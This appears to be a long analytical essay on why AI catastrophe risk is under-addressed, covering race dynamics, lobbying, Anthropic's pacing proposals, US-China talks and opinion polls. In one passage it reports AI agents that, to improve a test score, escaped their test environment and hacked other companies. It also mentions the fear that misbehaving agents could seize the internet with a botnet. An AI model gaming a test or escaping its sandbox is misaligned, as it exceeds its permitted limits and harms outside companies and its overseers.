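Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country would hold back if it were sure the other would too, since 4 is better than 3, but would race if it expected the other to race, since 2 is better than 0. On these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back if the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

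If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Reassuring each side that the other won't race is then useless, and only a penalty for racing will help.

Which game describes AI depends largely on how much the players think they would gain by winning with an unsafe system. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has nothing to gain from building it first, so it is in a stag hunt. A government that thinks the danger is remote and the winner's advantage is huge would race even against a rival it trusted completely. One player like this can be enough to make the others race too.

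Public statements are weak evidence of which kind a player is. Some heads of AI companies have called for the industry to slow down together, but someone who meant to cheat could easily say the same. Attitudes to inspection would be better evidence, because a country that wants to hold back needs others to believe it and so has good reason to let them check.

### Why a profitable hazard has defenders

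Profit also affects who turns up to argue about the rules. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. His grid can be filled in with examples from AI and asteroids:

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Asteroid searches funded from general taxes. Few people organise for or against. | Permission to sell advanced chips to a rival country. The sellers organise, and hardly anyone else does. |
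| **A few pay** | Safety rules for frontier AI developers. Those who would pay organise against. | Copyright disputes between AI companies and publishers. Both sides organise. |

Few people champion asteroid defence, but no industry opposes it. By contrast, a strict rule on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cost a handful of companies billions of dollars, while each member of the public would gain only a small reduction in risk. The companies therefore have far more reason to lobby than the public does. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because such rules tend to pass only when a skilled advocate rouses the public, often helped by a scandal.

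Lobbying is cheap compared with the sums invested in AI. Goldman Sachs expects worldwide AI investment to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. In their federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending more than $24 million on lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, nearly seven times its 2023 figure. A rule that cost investors 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion would cost $1 billion, about forty times what Meta spent. Companies and their investors can also spend money on election campaigns.

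For example, the profits from selling AI chips to China would go to a few companies, while any harm to American security would fall on the whole country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

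Nvidia has not always got its way. A scandal broke in late October 2026 over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and members of both parties tried to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and announced new compliance measures. This fits Wilson's account, in which a scandal can overcome an organised interest. But it is only indirect evidence about how society responds to catastrophic risk, since much of the argument over chips is about which country will lead in AI.

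Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, bring noise and pollution to particular towns, whose residents can organise. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre growth. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, live everywhere, so they have no town council to act for them.

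### The safety that companies have reason to buy

Profit can also encourage safety. Customers will not pay for a system that leaks their data or deletes their files. Courts can make companies pay for mistakes, as in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Insurers can charge careless firms more, and skilled engineers can leave an employer they think reckless. To this extent safety is a private good, and companies will provide some of it even where no law requires it.

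Some of that spending also helps with larger dangers. A company that wants its model to follow a customer's instructions must study how to make AI do what people intend. That research is also relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. But customers pay for reliability they can see, and they are unlikely to notice whether a model would behave differently in a situation that has never arisen. Making a model obey customers also doesn't protect against a customer who wants to build a weapon.

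Private incentives work best for harms that are frequent, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, and a worldwide catastrophe is none of these. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of killing 8 million people, about one person in a thousand. Even at $1 million a life, far below the American figure, the loss would be $8 trillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and they would not pay $11 billion to remove the risk. Jonathan Wiener calls this problem "underdeterrence". The gap would be even larger if the disaster killed everyone, although shareholders would then also be risking their own lives.

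Insurance doesn't close this gap. Insurers stay solvent because their customers rarely all suffer losses in the same year, but a worldwide catastrophe would bring all the claims at once. Ordinary policies exclude war and nuclear accidents for much the same reason. Employees may not be a reliable check either, because those who own shares in an AI company profit from its growth.

Private incentives are therefore likely to make AI products more reliable, but much less likely to protect against a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

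### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised more safety than its customers required. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and pledged to pause development if it could not provide them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

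The change closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that, in a race where all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. It also fits the prediction that companies will provide too little safety when a precaution would help their rivals gain on them. The new policy instead relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, which hold a company back far less than a pause would.

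One can defend the change as being in the public interest. In the race model only the winner's safety matters, so a careful team that drops out may let a careless one win. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world more dangerous. But every company can believe it is safer than its rivals. This defence also leaves out a benefit of the unconditional pledge. In a stag hunt, companies are more willing to hold back if they can count on another company to do so.

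Despite competition, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, and companies have also accepted some common steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A joint commitment removes one of the main reasons for skimping on safety, because no company falls behind when its rivals take the same step. But a company that broke a voluntary accord would face no legal penalty.

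### The argument from China

President Trump has used the race with China as a reason not to regulate. Before his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, he said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that this was China's position too. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump's stated reason was to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

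The argument has some force, because if the United States slowed down alone, it would bear the whole burden, and China might build the same systems with less care. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, takes this view. He argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. In the race model, his view corresponds to a high value of e.

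How much the United States can slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips. If that gave American developers a lead of even one year, they could use several months of it for safety work and still finish first. But a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

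Even a long lead over China would not make American companies careful, because each has American competitors close behind. Only a rule binding all of them could let them use the national lead for safety work. The China argument is strongest against a long pause by one country, and much weaker against domestic rules that would use up only part of the lead.

Xi's position also needs some discounting, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports both his call in November for AI always to remain under human control and his government's opposition to the new American chip rules. He may sincerely want both safety and chips, but we cannot tell from his words alone whether China would hold back if the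 United States did.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to start a new dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans and said the talks would cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks.

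On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

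Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country.

Free-riding is not much of an obstacle to an incident channel, because each country benefits directly from receiving warnings and neither has to slow down. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. But two countries could set one up and keep racing as before, so its existence is only weak evidence that they will accept limits.

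Trump and Xi went further, at least in words, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Following such a rule could put a military at a disadvantage, because armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than an enemy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

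On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, adding that superintelligence "may be too super". Two months earlier he had wanted to leave things as they were. KJZZ connects the announcement with a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. If so, he was responding to trouble that people could already see. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the summit in Shenzhen that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

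McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Guardrails that slowed both countries down would prove him wrong and be strong evidence against the prediction that states underprovide safety. Trump and Xi will have another chance to agree on such guardrails in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

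## Why do the companies building AI warn of catastrophe?

A company that profits from a hazard usually has good reason to deny it. In January 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, claiming that nobody had proved a link. Forty years later, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

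The makers of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, began the same way. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the science, and the industry resisted limits for most of the next decade. In 1986 DuPont and the American trade association endorsed international limits, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. By then the companies expected some regulation at home, and a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors.

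AI executives have warned, before any disaster has happened, that their own technology might kill everyone. Catastrophe-neglect theory does not predict this. If profit discourages precautions, it should also discourage executives from publicizing the danger.

But AI executives have less to lose by warning than tobacco executives did. The abilities that make AI dangerous are also what customers pay for, whereas smokers gain nothing from a more dangerous cigarette. The warnings are also mostly about future models. When people blame harm on a product already on sale, AI companies can behave more like other industries. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused a 16-year-old's suicide and blamed his misuse of the chatbot.

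### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Two months earlier, none of the three had signed an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, that asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

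Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on his 38-page essay describing a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a test, had escaped the test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

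A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, and 267 signed anonymously. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

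In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 12 September 2026 he thought the time to slow down had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

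He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the plan the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the voluntary White House accord in September alongside Altman, Amodei and Musk, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

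Some researchers have left AI companies and warned about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His colleague Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Others gave similar warnings but stayed, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

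On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI should surpass people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

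### Do they mean it?

The simplest explanation is that the executives believe what they say but think they cannot stop alone. In the race model, a developer who fears disaster may keep going because a less careful rival might otherwise win. If so, we should expect the executives to have warned of catastrophe before they had anything to sell, to make some sacrifices for safety, and to support rules that bind their own companies as well as others.

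The early record supports this. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was working on AI accidents by 2016. People with no AI company to promote say similar things. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that the attempt to build superintelligence was comparable to "playing Russian roulette".

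The companies' lobbying record is more mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal, although Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and then, after amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Brockman has since helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

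Both companies have accepted some delays. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead.

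But these costs have not stopped Anthropic from speeding up overall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's view, Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

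A person can also sincerely fear AI and still deceive themselves about the right response, because it is easier to believe in one that keeps their company in business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he does not think the company's standards are anywhere near high enough.

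### Do they want rules that burden their rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Large companies can gain from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The CFC makers' support for a treaty shows that a producer can back regulation for commercial reasons. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

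Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost his company little and its rivals more. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would remain independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom Anthropic admits by choice have no such power, and may earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside. He expects them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

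The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam worries about the regulator's power. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei says a lot about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could shut it down. He thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club" behind them.

Some of Anthropic's requests would plainly help its business. Willison (2026) notes that the company did not sign a public letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on them, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A crackdown would make it harder for competitors to copy Claude cheaply. He also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China.

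Other requests are harder to explain as attacks on rivals. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would make large developers, including Anthropic, publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Under a rating and assignment system, companies could not simply choose the most lenient evaluator, which partly answers Karpf. These duties would apply only to the most capable models, so a small start-up would escape them.

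Amodei also now asks for laws instead of relying on voluntary promises. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has begun its own 14-day version. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law written the same way would slow the leaders most and give those behind a chance to catch up. A company mainly interested in hurting its rivals would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

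He also opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a large company would usually prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. The final rules could still be captured, since Anthropic could propose fair rules and then win exemptions as Congress wrote the details. It would be safer for people with no stake in the company to write the rules, as Karpf recommends.

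### Are they advertising?

A warning that a product might take over the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, so it can serve as advertising. If advertising were the main motive, warnings should cluster around share sales and product launches and do the company little harm.

The timing of events in autumn 2026 fits a commercial motive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November. It went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule, and that outsiders cannot check the training delay because they never saw the original date.

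The rise in the share price is weak evidence, as Tech Trenches concedes. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, added Anthropic's shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Tech Trenches also accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. In October, the risk section of the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble.

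Advertising does not explain everything the companies did. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei later said probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The company also refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That dispute, though not about extinction, shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle. An advertiser would also have little reason to publicise agents that break into other companies, since customers want AI they can control.

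The warnings are hardest to explain as advertising when they come from researchers who have left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.

### Are they protecting themselves from blame?

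A company that has warned everyone can later say that governments failed to act. If this is why companies warn of catastrophe, we would expect their executives to put warnings on record, ask others to decide what is safe, and seek protection from lawsuits.

Some of the companies' conduct fits the theory. Anthropic disclosed the risks to investors in its prospectus, as the law requires. In its November statement, OpenAI asked for common standards across the industry and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If every company meets the same standard, it becomes harder to blame any one of them for setting it too low.

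But a warning gives a company little protection in court, because an injured person can use it to show that the company knew of the danger and carried on. This is one reason tobacco companies kept their own research secret. Amodei also says that obeying AI safety laws should not protect a company from being sued, but he wants companies to pay only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". A stricter rule would make them pay for any harm their systems caused, however careful they had been.

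Critics also charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Meredith Whittaker, who leads the Signal Foundation, has called the danger of extinction a "ghost story". On this view, the warnings suit the companies because nobody can sue over a disaster that has not happened, and because executives can appear responsible while regulators focus on hypothetical machines instead of existing products.

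In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) replies that the charge holds only if the danger is not real, and that those who make it seldom explain why they think it isn't. A company's motives do not settle whether the danger is real. The charge also fits the vague 2023 statement better than the 2026 warnings, many of which cite attacks that AI agents had already carried out on real companies.

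Sincere belief best explains why these warnings began so early and why some researchers gave up their jobs, but commercial interest better explains which rules the companies supported and how long they were willing to wait. The sincerity of the warnings matters for the theory because disbelief cannot be the main reason for weak precautions at a company whose chief executive, according to AP, sees a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". Competition and profit are more likely causes.

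### What people make of the warnings

Speakers are usually more convincing when they seem to argue against their own interests. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, 1966) reports an experiment in which people read the views of a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued that the courts should have less power, but was highly persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

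How much a company's warning should change a listener's mind depends on what they think the company would say if AI were not seriously dangerous. Suppose a listener gives a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and thinks a company would be three times as likely to warn if the danger were real. The warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. If the listener thinks the company would warn either way to attract investors, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

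Developers weaken their warnings further when they keep building AI after giving them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that the headline could have come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and sarcastically wished that someone were in a position to do something about it. But even a frightened developer may keep building in a race, so doing so is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Researchers who resign avoid this problem because their conduct matches their message.

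Experiments on AI warnings have mostly tested the message rather than who delivers it. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment in which people became more willing to support action on AI's present harms after reading about AI safety concerns. There was no sign that these concerns distracted people from present harms, but the experiment does not show whether a warning from Altman would work as well as one from an academic.

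*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. It found that 69 per cent had followed the news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. But 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

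Many Americans therefore seem to share the companies' stated wish for a slowdown but do not trust the companies to carry it out. This distrust has not made most people reject the proposal, and it may have strengthened the case for government rules. The poll cannot show that the warnings persuaded anyone, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation were in the news during the same months. People who worried about "serious harm to society" may also have been thinking of lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than a catastrophe.

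## Do people dismiss an AI catastrophe because none has happened?

Several well-known habits of mind should make it hard for people to believe that AI could kill everyone. But research on frightening technologies suggests that people would find AI alarming even before it has done much damage.

### Reasons to expect disbelief

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic should make one seem unlikely. Experience of smaller disasters may do little to correct this. Yudkowsky's chapter on biases cites a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains tended to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about.

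How people learn about a risk also matters. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had students choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2). Among students who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled. Other students had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked, and 72 per cent of them gambled. They typically stopped after about 15 presses in all, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss.

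People learn about AI both by using it and by reading about it. Hundreds of millions use chatbots, nearly always without harm, so experience should teach them that AI is safe. Reading a researcher's estimate of the risk is more like reading the odds, which made the students in Hertwig's study more cautious. His result therefore predicts only that heavy users of AI will be calmer than people who mostly read about it, not that everyone will dismiss the danger.

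Normalcy bias, the assumption that things will go on as they always have, can persist after a clear warning. After the first plane hit the World Trade Center in 2001, many people in the towers stopped to make calls or collect their things before leaving. The equivalent for AI is hearing developers' warnings and still planning for a future much like the present.

Yudkowsky also describes an absurdity heuristic, in which people reject a claim because it sounds strange. This saves time, since most strange claims are false, but it can also lead people to reject true ones. An accurate description of a smartphone would have sounded strange in 1900. People may likewise dismiss the claim that machines might exterminate us because it sounds like the plot of a film.

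*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) adds two more barriers. One is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every six months, it will be four times as great after one year and 1,024 times as great after five. Someone who assumes it will grow by the same amount every year as in the first would expect it to be only 16 times as great after five years. Even highly educated people make this mistake, including some who know about it. But the mistake should lead people to expect dangerous AI too late, not to think it will never come. It also matters only if AI keeps improving exponentially.

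The other barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. They conclude that most people will dismiss a message such as "everyone dies". This is the least secure of the explanations, because a 2022 project called Many Labs 4 repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in 21 laboratories and found no effect.

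### Reasons to expect alarm

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards far more than their death tolls seem to justify. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that people most fear hazards that inspire dread because they seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many at once, and hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th, below bicycles.

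An AI catastrophe has nearly all of these qualities, so Slovic's work predicts widespread fear. Nuclear power is an imperfect guide, however, because people already associated it with Hiroshima. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy but carry a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would want to hold off, yet similar claims about AI are now a normal part of public debate. He attributes the difference to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. People associate nuclear power with Chernobyl, but most know AI as a program that helps with their emails.

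Films may supply some of the missing images. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) suggest that someone who has just watched a film in which killer robots destroy the world may think AI more dangerous, and that people may come to believe in extinction simply because they keep seeing headlines about it. They propose experiments to test these effects but do not report any.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

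The clearest evidence on belief comes from an online poll of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In the poll, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Only 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

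Politics made only a modest difference. About 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Trump voters, although Trump had played down the danger.

Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government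 to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

These results are hard to reconcile with widespread disbelief, at least in the United States, and fit Slovic's findings better. They also count somewhat against Wiener, who expected experts to worry more than the public about this kind of danger. In the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, at least half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or less, however the question was worded. The comparison is rough because the researchers answered in 2023 and gave numbers, while Politico's respondents chose words.

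The September polls also came at an unusual moment. Politico's began the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and days after Coxon resigned. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in several earlier surveys were already concerned about losing control of AI.

### What a worried answer can mean

One person who calls a risk "moderate" may mean a 40 per cent chance and another 2 per cent. "Moderate" was also the most popular of Politico's answers, and people who have not thought much about a question often choose something in the middle. Some will invent an opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave a view on it. Unlike the Act, AI is real and well known, so invented opinions are unlikely to account for most of the 63 per cent,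 though they may account for some of the 17 per cent who were almost certain that humanity was doomed.

Many respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A terrorist with a chatbot is easier to picture than a machine with its own aims, because people remember terrorist attacks. Both could cause a catastrophe, but someone who fears only the terrorist may see little need for research on loss of control.

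Believing in the danger also doesn't make people prioritise it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. Some 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25 per cent of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. About two-thirds of the voters who did name AI did not think extinction likely, so their main concern was probably something else, such as jobs.

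Saying that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Rising prices or a sick relative need attention today, and a voter might reasonably name problems the government knows how to fix. Others may worry about AI but feel powerless to do anything about it, like Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll. His greatest worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that people could relate to it. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

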